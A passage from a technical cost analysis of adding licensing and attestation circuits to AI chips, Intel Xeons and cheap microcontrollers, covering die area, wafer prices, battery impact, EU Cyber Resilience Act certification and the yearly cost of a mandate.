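Reusing the chip's existing debugging counters would be the cheapest option, because the new circuits would consist mainly of a comparator and a lock. But firmware can access these counters, and on a PC the operating system can normally set them to any value. Ansari considers reusing them the weakest approach against a determined attacker. To enforce a licence, the chipmaker would have to add at least one counter that ordinary software could not write to. This would mean building a new 500-gate counter anyway,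 and the chip would still need to check signatures.

Petrie and colleagues take the opposite approach in their Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) proposal, which puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. This processor would monitor every instruction and all the data that enters or leaves, so it could enforce more detailed rules than a simple counter can. They recommend basing it on an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Ansari points out that one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but that an attacker who gets through it has defeated the whole system.

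Nobody has published a measurement of how much this would slow the chip. Even with the Bologna team's improvements, OpenTitan's SHA-256 engine would process about 150 MB a second at 500 MHz. A modern PC's memory can supply roughly 80 GB a second, over 500 times as much. A guarantee processor that had to hash all that data would need far larger engines than OpenTitan's, though one that only counted the data could be small.

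The delay would also depend on where the guard sat. A guard that added 10 nanoseconds to each transfer would make a read from a PC's main memory, which takes around 80 nanoseconds, about 12% longer. The same delay would be unnoticeable on a read from a solid-state drive, which takes tens of microseconds. On an ordinary computer, a guard on storage and network traffic therefore seems practical, while one on memory traffic could slow the machine noticeably. In either case, the enclosure would add to the cost of parts.

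### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors that need a licence for some of their functions. Its On Demand service let customers activate features on certain 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon server chips, either by paying once or by paying according to use. The features were mostly accelerators, which take over particular jobs from the main cores. Lenovo, which sells servers with these chips, lists one package with accelerators for encryption and compression, distributing work between cores, and moving data.

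In the interface that Intel (2022) describes, software delivers a licence through a 1,024-byte buffer called a "mailbox". Each licence contains its own 64-bit ID, the ID of its processor and a list of features to unlock. The processor keeps licences in non-volatile memory, along with a hash of the 384-bit elliptic-curve public key that authenticates them. It allows at most seven failed attempts before it must be restarted, which makes guessing impractical. It can also sign a report of its licences and meters, so it combines licensing with attestation.

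These parts closely resemble the ones Petrie's design needs, but Intel used them to measure use for billing. The meters count upwards, in seconds by default, and a master meter records how long the processor has had power. A Xeon without a licence loses only its optional features, so Intel never had to design On Demand for a computer that couldn't start.

The hardware also seems to suit occasional purchases better than daily renewals. Non-volatile memory wears out, and the chip warns its owner when it reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of its permitted updates. It also allows at most seven licence operations between restarts. Frequent renewals would need more durable storage or a temporary allowance like Petrie's.

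Intel hasn't published the area or cost of this hardware. The lock was probably much smaller than the accelerators it controlled, which took up silicon in every eligible chip whether or not the customer paid for them. Unlocking features by licence saved Intel money because, as ServeTheHome explains, the company could offer 52 versions of the processor instead of a separate one for each combination of accelerators. Customers got no discount on the chips for accepting the locks.

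Intel appears to have ended On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the project's public code repository in November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* says that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have the feature, and that Intel probably dropped it because it was unpopular. Intel had tried something similar years earlier with the Pentium G6950, a cheap PC processor whose owners could pay to unlock more of the chip.

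## Adding these circuits to microcontrollers that cost cents

The cheapest microcontrollers sell for 2 to 11 cents. On an 11-cent chip, a complete licence checker would take up about 4% of the die and cost less than half a cent. On a 2-cent chip, the same circuit would take up at least 40% of the die. Caliptra and OpenTitan's Earl Grey are far too large for either chip. Attestation is difficult on these chips even when the circuits fit, because the software needs more memory than some of them have, and a key and certificate can cost more than the chip.

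### Three chips and their prices in 2026

The Nyquest NY8A051H is an 8-bit microcontroller that cost 1.5 cents in high volume in July 2024, when ZeptoBars, a site that photographs bare chips, called it the cheapest in the world (*Nyquest NY8A051H*, 2024). Its die measures 497 by 418 µm, so a 300 mm wafer can hold about 337,000 of them. The chip has 48 bytes of working memory, and its program memory can be written only once.

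Puya's PY32F002A is a much more capable chip, with a 32-bit Arm core and flash memory that the customer can rewrite. CNX Software's *Meet Puya PY32* reports a price of under 8 cents each in orders of 5,000. Puya's main business is flash memory, which may help explain the price. Carlson points out in *The cheapest flash microcontroller you can buy is actually an Arm Cortex-M0+* that flash is often the most expensive design a chipmaker has to license.

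The third chip, WCH's CH32V003, has a 32-bit RISC-V core and costs about 10 cents. In *WCH CH32V003* (2024), ZeptoBars measures the die at 1,732 by 1,172 µm and guesses that the process is around 90 nm, because the die of an older STMicroelectronics chip has 4.39 times the area. If the older chip uses a 180 nm process, scaling by area gives 180 ÷ √4.39 = 86 nm, which supports the guess.

| | NY8A051H | PY32F002A | CH32V003 |
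|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 8-bit | 32-bit, 24 MHz | 32-bit, 48 MHz |
| Program memory | 1,024 words, written once | 20 KB flash | 16 KB flash |
| Working memory | 48 bytes | 3 KB | 2 KB |
| Die area | 0.21 mm² | – | 2.03 mm² |
| Earlier price | 1.58 cents | just under 8 cents | 10.4 cents |
| Price in 2026 | 1.73 cents | 8.3 cents | 10.6 cents |

The 2026 prices come from the Chinese distributor LCSC and are for the largest order sizes it lists, typically 4,000 chips or more. The Nyquest price is only a guide, because LCSC had none of those chips in stock.

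These prices have risen by only 2–9%, much less than the increases larger microcontroller makers announced this year. In January, China Micro Semicon raised its microcontroller and flash prices by 15–50%, according to DigiconAsia's *Mature‑node chip prices rise amid AI‑driven power‑component crunch* (2026). STMicroelectronics reportedly planned its second increase of the year for 28 June (TrendForce, *STMicroelectronics Reportedly Set for Second MCU Price Hike This Year*, 2026). In August, Liu reported that Holtek was raising the price of every microcontroller it sells (*Holtek raises MCU prices by up to 20%*, 2026).

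Distributors may still be selling chips they bought before the increases, so the three cheap chips could become more expensive. Small buyers already pay more. The price of the CH32V003 in an order of five rose 15%, from 19.1 cents in an older listing, LCSC's *WCH(Jiangsu Qin Heng) CH32V003J4M6*, to 21.9 cents.

Foundries also plan further price increases. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) reports that TSMC has already notified several customers. 丰 puts the rise at up to 10% for nodes that include 28 nm. 赵 (2026) reports in *报道：意法半导体计划今年第二次上调MCU价格，6月28日生效* that UMC, another large foundry, plans wider price talks in 2027.

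Price changes like these can easily exceed the cost of the security and licensing circuits. A 20% rise like Holtek's would add 2.1 cents to the price of a CH32V003, which is five times the cost of a complete licence checker at the 90 nm wafer price used so far.

### How much of the price is silicon

At $3,000 per wafer, silicon costs 5.0 cents per mm². The CH32V003's 2.03 mm² die would then cost 10.2 cents, nearly the whole price of the finished chip. Unless WCH sells at a loss, it must pay much less for its wafers.

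The Nyquest chip comes in the same kind of eight-pin plastic package as the other two chips. It sells for under 2 cents, which covers the silicon as well as packaging and testing, so packaging and testing must cost less than that. The smart-card study's figure for the two was €0.23. Security chips need longer tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a mass-produced secure element could eventually cost less than the 30–40 cents that seemed plausible from the smart-card figures.

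A rough division of the price needs a few assumptions. Suppose the distributor keeps 10% of the price and the chipmaker has a gross margin of 30% on the rest. For the CH32V003, this leaves

10.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 6.7 cents

for making the chip. If packaging and testing cost 1 cent, the silicon costs 5.7 cents, or 2.8 cents per mm². That corresponds to a wafer price of about $1,700.

Nyquest probably uses an older process on 200 mm wafers. At an assumed $600 per wafer, with the same 85% of the surface usable, silicon costs 2.25 cents per mm². The die would then cost 0.47 cents, which gives this estimated breakdown:

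| | NY8A051H | CH32V003 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 0.5 cents (27%) | 5.7 cents (54%) |
| Packaging and testing | 0.6 cents (36%) | 1.0 cents (9%) |
| Chipmaker's margin | 0.5 cents (27%) | 2.9 cents (27%) |
| Distributor's margin | 0.2 cents (10%) | 1.1 cents (10%) |

The margins are guesses, but different margins wouldn't change the main result. Silicon is roughly half the price of the larger chip and perhaps a quarter of the price of the smaller one. The PY32F002A costs nearly as much as the CH32V003 and has similar memory, so its price probably breaks down similarly.

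The package can affect a chip's price as much as a good deal of silicon. LCSC charges 13.8 cents for the CH32V003 in a 20-pin package, 3.2 cents more than for the 8-pin version, and ZeptoBars thinks both contain the same die. A licensing circuit wouldn't need any extra pins, so a chip with one could still use the cheaper package.

Prices for 200 mm wafers are also rising. TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) reported in January that foundries were considering increases of 5–20%, partly because TSMC and Samsung were closing production lines. A 20% rise would add 0.1 cents to the cost of the Nyquest die.

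### What fits on each die

To place a circuit on these dies, multiply its gate count by the area of a gate with wiring room, 4.2 µm² at 90 nm, and add any memory at about 75 KB per mm². A complete licence checker has about 20,000 gates, so

- its area is 20,000 × 4.2 µm² = 0.084 mm²;
- it takes up 0.084 ÷ 0.21 = 40% of the Nyquest die, or 0.084 ÷ 2.03 = 4% of the WCH die;
- its silicon costs 0.084 × 5.0 = 0.4 cents.

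The VRASED monitor, which guards an attestation routine, has about 800 gates. Its 2.3 KB of RAM and 4.5 KB of ROM take up far more room, about 0.09 mm². The same steps give estimates for the other circuits:

| Circuit at 90 nm | Area (mm²) | Compared with the NY8A051H die | Compared with the CH32V003 die | Silicon cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRASED monitor alone | 0.003 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
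| VRASED with its memory | 0.094 | 45% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Fuses for a 256-bit key | 0.01 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| SRAM PUF for a 256-bit key | 0.055 | 26% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 10,000-gate licensing block | 0.042 | 20% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Complete licence checker | 0.084 | 40% | 4% | 0.4 |
| OpenTitan's Earl Grey | 14 | 67 times | 7 times | 70 |
| Caliptra 1.0 | 20 | nearly 100 times | 10 times | 103 |

Nobody has built these circuits into these chips, so every figure in the table is an estimate. WCH would probably pay less than the costs shown. At 2.8 cents per mm², each cost would fall by 44%, and the licence checker would cost about a quarter of a cent.

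The table understates the cost for Nyquest. If its process is 180 nm, each gate takes four times the area the table assumes. The complete licence checker would then need 0.34 mm², 1.6 times the area of the existing die. At 2.25 cents per mm², it would cost about 0.8 cents, or 44% of the chip's price.

Neither die seems to have unused space for the added circuits, so both would probably have to be larger. Their size is probably set by the existing circuits rather than the connection pads, since each die has room for more pads than it needs. The CH32V003 has a perimeter of 5.8 mm, which fits about 58 pads at a spacing of 0.1 mm, and a 20-pin package needs far fewer. The Nyquest die has room for 18 pads and needs about eight.

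Caliptra 1.0 wouldn't fit on the CH32V003 even with much less logic, because its 500 KB of memory alone would take up 6.6 mm² at 90 nm, more than three times the area of the chip's die. If WCH moved to 28 nm, Caliptra would need 2.5 mm², which is still larger than the present chip.

Protection against physical attack makes even a single engine from these designs large. Earl Grey's masked AES engine would take up 0.47 mm² at 90 nm, which is 23% of the CH32V003's die area and more than twice the Nyquest's entire die area. Attestation with good protection against power analysis is therefore expensive for a 10-cent chip and too expensive for a 2-cent one. A licence checker avoids this cost because it needs no masking.

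At 3 cents per device, a key and certificate would also add 28% to the price of a CH32V003 and 173% to the price of the Nyquest chip. Factories can spend very little time on each chip. The Nyquest chip's full price of 1.73 cents would pay for only 0.6 seconds on a $100-an-hour tester that handles one chip at a time, so Nyquest must test its chips faster than that, test many at once or use cheaper equipment. Taking even a tenth of a second per chip to generate a key could noticeably slow production.

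### Fitting the code into memory

The three chips differ in memory even more than in price. VRASED's attestation routine needs 2.3 KB of RAM while it runs, slightly more than the CH32V003's 2 KB. It would fit in the PY32F002A's 3 KB but would leave only about 700 bytes for the customer's program. The VRASED variant that reserves no RAM would avoid this limit, but the program would lose whatever it had stored in the RAM the routine uses.

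This is mostly a limitation of VRASED's code, which comes from a formally verified library that isn't optimized to save memory. SHA-256 needs 32 bytes for its running state and 64 bytes for the data block it is processing. With working values, the key and the nonce, a compact version of the whole routine would need perhaps 300 bytes. This version would fit in the CH32V003's RAM and leave about 1.7 KB free, but somebody would have to verify the new code.

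Program memory is less of a problem on the two larger chips. VRASED's 4.5 KB of code would fill 28% of the CH32V003's flash and 23% of the PY32F002A's. The chip would have to lock that part of the flash permanently, because an owner who could rewrite the routine could make it report anything. Putting the code in ROM would free that flash for the customer at a cost of up to 0.3 cents.

The Nyquest chip has no room for such a routine. SHA-256 needs 96 bytes just for its state and one block of data, which is twice the chip's working memory. A check based on AES could run in about 32 bytes, leaving 16 for everything else. But the usual AES software also contains a table of 256 values, which alone would fill about a quarter of the chip's program memory.

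A hardware engine would not use that memory. The 2,400-gate AES engine that Moradi and colleagues described would take up 5% of the Nyquest die at 90 nm or about 19% at 180 nm, but it has no protection against power analysis.

Attestation would give a server little useful information about this chip. The factory writes the program once, the customer can't update it, and malware has no practical way to install itself, so an attestation would normally give the same result throughout the chip's life. It could still show that nobody had swapped the chip for one with a different program, but that proof would cost more than the chip, and a regulator would need a strong reason to want it for a toy or a night light.

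A licence check in software would be practical on the CH32V003. Verifying a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature takes very roughly 1 KB of RAM and 6 KB of code. The RAM is available if the check runs at start-up, before the customer's program needs it. The processor has no multiply instruction, so one check would probably take several seconds even at 48 MHz. That delay is acceptable once a month but would be annoying every time someone switches on a lamp.

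The saving from using software depends on whether the flash has spare room. If it does, the remaining circuits cost only 0.03 cents. If the maker has to add 6 KB of ROM, the ROM could cost 0.4 cents, as much as the hardware checker. The hardware would also be much faster than the software.

### One microamp or one attestation a day

For a device that runs on a coin cell, the constant current that a circuit draws usually matters more than the energy for occasional checks. Carlson tested the PY32F030, a larger relative of the PY32F002A, and measured 5 µA in its low-power stop mode. At 3 volts, a cell that stores 2,400 joules would last

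2,400 J ÷ (5 µA × 3 V) = 160 million seconds, or 5.1 years.

This assumes that the device sleeps nearly all the time, and it ignores the cell's slow loss of charge with age.

An extra microamp of standby current raises the total to 6 µA and shortens the battery's life by about ten months, to 4.2 years. That microamp uses 3 µW × 86,400 seconds = 259 millijoules a day.

Now suppose the device instead attests a 16 KB program once a day. With code as slow as VRASED's, at 880 cycles per byte, the check takes 14.4 million cycles, or 0.3 seconds at 48 MHz. If the chip draws 7 mA while it runs, the check uses

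7 mA × 3 V × 0.3 s = 6.3 millijoules.

The extra microamp therefore uses as much energy as 41 attestations a day. One attestation a day shortens the battery's life by only about nine days, so faster code would save little.

The device also has to send its reply to the server. This takes little extra energy if the reply goes out with data the device was already going to send. Opening a Wi-Fi connection just for the attestation could take a second or two at around 100 mA, which is 300–600 millijoules. The radio could therefore use more energy than either the check or the extra microamp of standby current.

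An extra microamp shortens battery life even more in a chip with a lower standby current. Carlson notes that STMicroelectronics' STM32F030 uses less than half as much current as the Puya chip in stop mode. At 2 µA, the coin cell would in theory last 12.7 years, and one extra microamp would reduce that to 8.5 years.

At the 90 nm leakage rate used so far, 2 nW per gate, a microamp is enough for about 1,500 gates. A complete licence checker left switched on would draw 13 µA and shorten the Puya chip's battery life from 5.1 years to 1.4. But Carlson's measurement suggests that this rate is too high for microcontrollers designed for batteries, because 5 µA would then cover only 7,500 gates, about half of a minimal 32-bit core. Puya must be switching off part of the chip or using transistors that leak less, and the designer of a licence checker could do the same. The counter, which has to stay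 on, would draw about a third of a microamp at most.

### What the RP2350's price suggests

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is a cheap microcontroller with a fuller set of security features. It supports secure boot with elliptic-curve signatures and stores a fingerprint of the approved public key in its 8 KB of antifuse memory. It also has a SHA-256 engine, a random-number generator, Arm's TrustZone and circuits that detect attempts to disturb its power supply.

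When it launched in August 2024, the RP2350 cost 80 cents per chip in reels of 3,400. Its predecessor, the RP2040, cost 70 cents in the same quantity and had no secure boot. Both are 40 nm chips that keep their programs in a separate flash chip, so they make a better comparison than the RP2350 and the CH32V003.

The 10-cent difference also paid for improvements unrelated to security. The RP2350 has faster cores, an optional pair of RISC-V cores and 520 KB of working memory instead of 264 KB. At 40 nm, the extra 256 KB would take up 0.67 mm² and cost about 4.8 cents, nearly half the difference. Even 100,000 gates of security logic would cost less than a cent.

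The price difference also suggests that antifuses are smaller than the 40 µm² per bit assumed so far. At that size, the RP2350's 65,536 bits would take up 2.6 mm² and cost 19 cents, almost twice the price difference. Antifuses in a large array are probably many times smaller. The estimates for licensing schemes that use thousands of antifuses are therefore probably too high, although even a small array needs circuits to write and read it.

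Prices are weak evidence about costs, however, because chipmakers also set them by what customers will pay. A reader commenting on Carlson's article reports that the PY32F002A has all the working memory and other features of a more expensive PY32F030 version, but that Puya doesn't advertise them all. If that is right, Puya sells the same silicon for about 8 cents as the PY32F002A and, by Carlson's figures, for 30 cents or more as the PY32F030. Raspberry Pi could likewise have accepted a lower margin on the RP2350 to win customers, in which case the added circuits might have cost more than 10 cents.

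The RP2350 is strong evidence that secure boot doesn't have to make a microcontroller expensive. Ten cents is 14% of the RP2040's price, but it is almost the full price of a CH32V003, so WCH couldn't add everything the RP2350 adds without roughly doubling the chip's price. A version with only the ROM code, a few hundred fuses and a locked debugging port would be much cheaper.

Buying a separate security chip wouldn't save a small manufacturer much. A CH32V003 with a blank secure element costs about 66 cents, while the RP2350 costs 80 cents plus the price of a flash chip. The RP2350 can block an unapproved program from starting, whereas the secure element depends on the CH32V003 to act on the result of its check.

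Raspberry Pi offered a prize, eventually $20,000, to anyone who could extract a secret from the RP2350's antifuse memory, and in January 2025 it announced four winning entries. One researcher disturbed the power to that memory during start-up, which restored debugging access that the antifuses had disabled. Other entrants used a laser or read the antifuses with an ion beam. Later that year, Raspberry Pi released a revised chip that fixed several of the flaws. Most owners of a 10-cent device would never attempt such attacks, but if many chips share a key, anyone who recovers it from one chip could unlock all of them.

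## Engineering, certification and the total bill under a mandate

If a law required a licence checker in every new microcontroller, phone and PC, the added silicon would cost roughly $120 million a year worldwide. Redesigning and certifying the chips would probably cost more than that. If the law instead required a separate security chip in each device, the cost would be about $18.5 billion a year.

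The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a useful comparison because it covers cheap connected devices and has an official cost estimate, though it does not require licensing counters or attestation to a government.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Act covers hardware and software whose normal use includes a data connection to another device or a network. It applies to a Wi-Fi thermostat, but not to a toy that plays recorded sounds and can't connect to anything. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's latest guidance, the connection must carry deliberately encoded information, so a plain electrical signal doesn't count. Many products built around 2-cent chips are probably outside the Act because they have no such connection.

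The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to assess each product's risks and choose protections to match. Where applicable, a product must be sold with no known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, accept security updates, and protect its data and programs from tampering. Manufacturers must also keep a list of software components, test their products regularly and supply security updates, normally free of charge. These duties last for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

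None of this prescribes a particular circuit. A manufacturer could protect a program with secure boot or choose another method. Parts of the text would fit badly with licensing. The Act protects programs against changes "not authorised by the user", while a licensing circuit enforces an outside party's rules against the user. The Act also calls for protecting the availability of a product's essential functions, which would be hard to reconcile with a thermostat that stopped heating because the licensing server was down. A government that wanted licensing would therefore need a separate law, and might have to amend this one.

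The Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). This duty also covers products they sold earlier. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, and the Commission kept to that date when it published its guidance in July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

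A device that reaches the market before that date is exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies it later. New units of an old model aren't exempt, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by ZVEI, the German electrical industry association. But according to Orrick, the manufacturer doesn't have to redesign the model if a risk assessment shows that its existing protections are good enough. A chipmaker in that position has to write documents, which is much cheaper than buying new masks.

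### How added circuits change a chip's legal class

The Act sorts products by their core function, and the class determines who has to check them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines the classes for chips:

| Type of chip | Class | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller without security functions | Ordinary | The manufacturer |
| Microcontroller with security functions | Important, Class I | The manufacturer, if it follows an official standard |
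| Tamper-resistant microcontroller | Important, Class II | An outside body |
| Secure element or TPM | Critical | An outside body, or a certification scheme if the EU requires one |

The relevant security functions include encryption, secure key storage and random-number generation, if they are meant to protect something beyond the chip itself, such as a secure start-up chain. The boundaries above Class I depend on AVA_VAN, a five-step scale of resistance to attack from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Class II covers microcontrollers designed for level 2 or 3, and secure elements start at level 4.

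Nearly every circuit that a licensing or attestation scheme needs is on that list. Adding one to a plain microcontroller would probably move the chip from the ordinary class into Class I. If the chip also had to resist an owner with laboratory equipment, it could fall into Class II, where the manufacturer can't assess it alone. Certification might then cost far more than the extra silicon, which might add only half a cent.

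A product doesn't take on the class of the chip inside it, so putting a Class II microcontroller in a lamp doesn't make the lamp a Class II product. The lamp's maker must check that the chip is suitable, but one evaluation of the chip can serve every product that uses it.

The standards for these assessments are late. CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) was still a draft in April, with publication listed for February 2027. That would give chipmakers ten months before the main duties start, which is little time if a chip needs new masks.

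### The Commission's estimate and its critics

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimates what the Act would cost manufacturers. It starts with an average development cost of €140,000 per product, where a product means a whole model and not a single device. An academic model suggests that secure development adds 30.5% to this, or €42,700. The Commission then multiplies each extra cost by 249,513 hardware products, after leaving out the manufacturers it assumes already do the work:

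| Extra cost | Per product | Share of products affected | Total for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development | €42,700 | 50% | €5.3 billion |
| Self-assessment | €18,400 | 60% | €2.8 billion |
| Documents and reporting | €12,600 | 100% | €3.1 billion |

The total is €11.2 billion, or €11.3 billion if outside bodies assessed a tenth of the products at €25,000 each. Adding software brings the total to about €29 billion, or 2% of the €1.485 trillion in annual revenue that IoT Insider gives for the affected market.

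A manufacturer with none of these measures in place would pay €73,700 for one model. That is €7.37 per device for a company that sells 10,000 thermostats and about 7 cents for one that sells a million. Even 7 cents is many times the silicon cost of a licence checker.

These averages are weak evidence about any particular product, especially chips. A single mask set at 65 nm costs about $500,000, several times the European Commission's figure for developing a whole product. The Commission couldn't separate one-off costs from recurring ones, and its figure for documents and reporting comes from a single survey estimate that it couldn't verify. Its examples of testing costs range from €5,000 for a laptop to €126,000 for a router, although router makers were already paying 90% of that.

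The European Commission's internal review, the *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), raised similar doubts about an earlier draft. It was "positive with reservations", called the analysis of costs and benefits incomplete, and asked for a better account of how reliable the figures were. The estimated cost of assessing products fell by nearly a quarter within a few months, from €10.6 billion in the draft to €8.1 billion in the final version, so the €29 billion is probably best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

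Outside critics have mostly objected to the Act's burden on small companies rather than its purpose. The German think tank cep supported the broad scope because attackers can get into a network through even an unimportant device. But it thought the two years originally proposed were unrealistic for small firms, which make up over 90% of manufacturers. The final Act gives them three. ZVEI also supports the goal but objects to how much the Act covers. Bitkom (2026), which represents German digital companies, warns that certification is a fixed cost that small producers must spread over fewer units. It expects some small suppliers to question whether certifying a low-volume product is worth it.

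### One-off costs for a chip

Bitkom's point applies even more strongly to chips, because so much of the cost comes before the first sale. The following ranges are for adding a licence checker to an existing microcontroller at 65–90 nm:

| One-off cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign and verification | $500,000 | $3 million |
| New masks | $300,000 | $1 million |
| Licence for a security block | Nothing | $1 million |
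| Security evaluation | $30,000 | $1 million |
| Total | $830,000 | $6 million |

Most of these numbers are estimates, since design firms and laboratories usually quote privately. The mask figures are based on the $500,000 set at 65 nm. A 90 nm set should be cheaper, and the high figure allows for a second 65 nm set in case the first has a mistake. The licence can cost nothing because open designs such as OpenTitan are free to use, though somebody still has to adapt them.

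The low figure for evaluation has better support. The European Commission gives €25,000–35,000 for a basic French security certificate and about €40,000 for a Dutch one. SESIP, a method designed for connected devices and their chips, might cost about as much at its lowest levels. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, probably costs a few hundred thousand dollars, including consultants and fixes. A Common Criteria evaluation that includes serious physical attacks could approach $1 million. A maker would normally choose one of these unless its customers insisted on more.

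Dividing the totals by the number of chips gives:

| Cost per chip | 1 million chips | 100 million chips | 1 billion chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off costs, low | 83 cents | 0.8 cents | 0.08 cents |
| One-off costs, high | $6.00 | 6 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Silicon for a licence checker at 90 nm | 0.4 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.4 cents |

The one-off costs exceed the total cost of the added silicon until the maker has sold about 200 million chips in the low case ($830,000 ÷ $0.0042 per chip) or 1.4 billion in the high case. At 10 cents each, 200 million chips would bring in about $20 million in sales. WCH or Puya might sell that many of a popular design, but a maker of specialised microcontrollers might never do so.

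Large security blocks are different because their silicon is expensive. Earl Grey would need 70 cents of silicon per chip at 90 nm, so the total silicon cost would exceed the one-off costs once between 1.2 and 8.6 million chips had been made.

Waiting for the chip's next redesign, which needs new masks anyway, saves the most money and lowers the totals to about $530,000 and $5 million. Phone chips get new designs almost every year, so a mandate with two years' notice would rarely force their makers to buy extra masks. Some microcontrollers stay in production for more than a decade, and their makers would have to choose between redesigning early and withdrawing the chip.

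A security flaw can make a manufacturer pay some of these costs again. Raspberry Pi had to revise the RP2350 after researchers broke into it, and a certified chip would probably need at least a partial new evaluation after such a revision.

### An annual total

About 30 billion microcontrollers, 1.1 billion phones and 250 million PCs ship worldwide each year. These are estimates, not published counts. The microcontroller figure is the least certain because it depends on what counts as a microcontroller, and it could be wrong by a third.

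The added cost per device depends on what the law demands. A licence check alone needs only silicon. Attestation also needs a key and certificate, at about 3 cents, plus more circuitry. A third possibility is a separate part, which means a secure element for microcontrollers and phones, or a discrete TPM for PCs:

| | Licence check only | Attestation and licence check on the chip | Separate security chip |
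|---|---|---|---|
| Each microcontroller | 0.4 cents | 4 cents | 58 cents |
| Each phone | 0.01 cents | 9 cents | 58 cents |
| Each PC | 0.01 cents | 9 cents | $2 |
| All microcontrollers | $120 million | $1.2 billion | $17.4 billion |
| All phones | $0.1 million | $100 million | $640 million |
| All PCs | under $0.1 million | $23 million | $500 million |
| Total per year | $120 million | $1.3 billion | $18.5 billion |

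The phone and PC figures overstate new spending, because most of these devices already have a root of trust and a key. Correcting this would hardly change the totals, since microcontrollers are so numerous that they account for over 90% of the cost in every column.

The total depends most on whether the circuit is built into the chip or added as a separate part, a choice that changes it by about $17 billion a year. The price of the separate part is uncertain. If mass production cut the price of a secure element from 50 cents to 30, the bill for microcontrollers alone would fall by $6 billion. Giving each microcontroller its own key adds $900 million. A 20% rise in wafer prices would add only $24 million to the cost of a licence check, so errors in the wafer prices used here have very little effect.

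The bill also depends heavily on how many devices the law covers. A microcontroller in a toy or an electric toothbrush usually has no way to fetch a licence, so a law that covered every microcontroller would either disable many such devices or need licences that never expire. Limiting the law to connected devices, as the Cyber Resilience Act does, would avoid this. If a fifth of microcontrollers were in connected devices, which is a guess, microcontrollers' share of the bill would fall to $24 million, $240 million or $3.5 billion.

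A mandate would also bring one-off costs. If the world's microcontrollers use 1,000 silicon designs (many part numbers share a die), redesigning and certifying them all would cost $0.8–6 billion, or $170 million to $1.2 billion a year spread over five years. Even the low end exceeds the $120 million of silicon for a licence check. With a separate security chip, microcontroller makers would avoid most of this cost, but thousands of device makers would have to redesign their circuit boards.

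### Keeping the licences coming

Hardware costs depend on how many devices people buy in a year, while running costs depend on how many are in use. If connected microcontrollers and PCs last five years and phones last four, about 36 billion devices would need licences at any time.

AWS's lowest price for a certificate, 0.1 cents, gives a rough idea of what issuing a licence might cost:

| Renewal | Cost per device per year | Total per year |
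|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.1 cents | $36 million |
| Monthly | 1.2 cents | $430 million |
| Weekly | 5.2 cents | $1.9 billion |
| Daily | 36.5 cents | $13 billion |

If licences were renewed daily, they would cost more than the hardware unless every device also had a separate security chip. Checking attestations as often might cost about as much as the licences, but the authority would also have to keep its list of approved software up to date, and that list could be very long for cheap devices.

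But the AWS price is a retail price, and the computing behind it costs very little. Daily licences for 36 billion devices would require about 420,000 signatures a second. If one server can make 20,000 a second, 21 servers could handle the average load. A hundred servers would leave room for busy periods and breakdowns. At $10,000 each a year, they would cost $1 million a year, less than a ten-thousandth of the $13 billion.

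A public authority that ran its own system would therefore pay mainly for guarded buildings, staff and help for people whose devices had stopped working. If one device in a thousand led to a support call each year, at $5 a call, the calls alone would cost $180 million a year.
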